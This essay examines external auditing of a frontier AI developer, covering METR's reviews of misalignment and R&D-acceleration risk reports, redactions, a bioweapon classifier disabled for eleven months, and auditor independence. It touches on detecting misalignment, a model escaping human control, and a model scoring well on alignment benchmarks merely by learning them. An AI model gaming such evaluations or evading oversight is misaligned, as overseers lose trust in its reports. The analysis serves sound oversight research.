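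In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's claim that misalignment risk was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their light review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

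A headline that METR "agrees with Anthropic" would therefore be true but misleading, because METR was giving its own opinion of the risk. An accountant who believed that a company was solvent but that its accounts failed to show it would not approve the accounts. The reasons also matter, since a conclusion that the risk is low may not hold for the next model if it depends on the current models not being capable enough to do great harm.

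### What readers could not see

Reviewers often see more than the public. For its March review, METR received a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had withheld from publication. In October, withheld examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The redactions were most extensive in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered.

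Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports METR's objection that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", rather than easily form their own view from the published figures. On one index of benchmark results, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

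The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

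Under its policy, Anthropic treats its models as "highly capable" if AI at least doubles the company's normal rate of progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. It must then get a full external review of any risk report whose redactions prevent readers from judging the risk for themselves. Anthropic has a large say in whether this review is compulsory, because it decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are that serious.

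METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

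Anthropic also had Claude check the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an instance of Claude Mythos 5 searched internal messages, documents and code for 24 minutes. It judged the section on misalignment largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published the criticism. This internal check was useful but not independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and the report was partly about that same model.

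Evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic also gave them desks and company hardware, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This removes a weakness of the earlier reviews, but the evaluators may still be unable to publish the confidential evidence behind their conclusions.

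### The safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August disclosed a failure that earlier checks had missed. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly.

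A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so the affected conversations never reached Anthropic's reviewers.

An auditor who sampled the classifiers' logs would not have found the gap, because the logs contained only conversations that had gone through the classifiers. To find it, the auditor would have had to compare the total number of exchanges with the models to the number the classifiers had checked. Anthropic had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, but it may not have covered these platforms, and even if it did, such a certificate does not show that a particular filter is on.

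After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 conversations and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

All 30 conversations in the sample were clean, but at 95% confidence, up to about 34 of the full 378 could still have been bad. Red-teaming was also a good place for a malicious contractor to hide, and Anthropic acknowledged that one could probably have gotten such a job. Staff could have read the other 348 conversations in a few weeks at most, which would have given better evidence than the sample.

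The February report rated this risk very low while the gap was still open. Anthropic now says the risk at that time was low rather than very low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused real harm, but it now thinks other such problems are more likely to exist.

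METR's published reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research but not biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of any section, and the one on biological weapons would have been a good first choice, but thezvi noted at the time that the Trust had not demanded any.

### How much should an auditor see?

An auditor who spends a few weeks reading one report cannot offer as much confidence as one who spends months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that would show readers this difference.

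At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They can query several versions of the model and see a limited amount of non-public information. A second-level audit takes months and also covers the company's practices. Auditors get partial access to its systems' internals, and they can remove safeguards to see what each one contributes. They also see unredacted safety cases and records of governance decisions and past incidents, and they interview staff. The highest level is continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the company.

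The second level suits human sign-off better than the first. An auditor who can only query a model cannot find out whether the executives who approved it had read the objections. The auditor needs to see the decision records and ask people what happened.

METR's work does not fit neatly into these levels. For its November assessment, it saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores and interviewed researchers, but according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Auditors should therefore list what they saw as well as name a level. The word "limited" could also confuse readers, because the proposal uses it for the first level's access and duration, while ISAE 3000 uses it for how strong a conclusion the auditor can give.

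One evaluator can also ask the same questions about several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Such comparisons make it harder for a company to present an unusual weakness as normal practice.

Governments are trying to build up the AI auditing profession. The UK's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, sets out plans for a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics for AI auditors and define the skills and information they need. These could later support a certification scheme. The UK government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. A voluntary code will do little where a company refuses to give auditors access, so the work on access may matter most.

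### When the company picks its own auditor

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding debts that Andersen had not exposed.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company for access. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end any authority METR has over it at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

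Anthropic's policy bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. The people who carry out the review must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The policy does not rule out friendships or a shared office, which are harder to define but can also make criticism awkward.

METR repeatedly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which somewhat weakens the charge that it cannot criticise the company. But nobody knows what a more independent reviewer would have found, and criticising a report is easier than telling a company to stop a launch, which METR has no power to do.

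*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The study tested these changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. The results also may not carry over to frontier AI, where there are far fewer qualified auditors and misalignment is harder to measure than pollution.

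AI companies could copy much of this now. They could pay into a common fund, let an independent body assign evaluators, and have a second team repeat part of the work. A regulator that received every report unredacted could check whether the evaluators had been too lenient.

### Auditing without settled criteria

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI safety. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned during training to do well on it. Cotra wants the evidence to be more open so that the field can work out which methods deserve trust.

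This objection is serious under ISAE 3000, because an accountant who lacks suitable criteria should decline the engagement. An accountant who gave a confident opinion on whether a frontier model is "safe" would be promising more than anyone can deliver.

But many narrower questions have clear criteria, such as whether the classifiers ran on all traffic, or whether both executives received the critical comments before they approved the report. Auditors can answer these without a theory of misalignment. They can also report only what they tested and found, without giving an overall opinion. Accountants call this *agreed-upon procedures*. For the larger questions, METR's practice of giving a best guess and explaining its doubts is more honest than a pass or fail.

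A company that writes its own criteria can change them. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since almost any useful model helps a little. But thezvi expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless. An auditor could counter this by reporting the result under both the old and new wording for at least a year.

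### Correct procedure, wrong answer

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. Under the policy, the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For the February risk report, a reviewer could have confirmed that experts drafted it, colleagues commented and the right executives approved it. The report would have passed these checks even though 50,000 people were using models without the biological filters.

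Procedural audits are still worth having. They are cheaper than a full technical review, their criteria are clear, and they can catch a late evaluation or a missing approval before skipping steps becomes normal. Without them, the public has only the company's word that it followed its own rules. But people may treat a clean procedural report as evidence that the models are safe, and staff may put their effort into paperwork because that is what the auditor will check.

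To reduce that danger, the auditor can follow a few decisions from beginning to end as well as using a checklist. In the housing office, the auditor might take ten withheld payments, read the original documents and phone the tenants to ask what happened to their rent. Ten cases are too few to estimate a fault rate, but one tenant who had sent in the missing letter twice could point to a fault that does not show up in 12,000 properly completed approval records.
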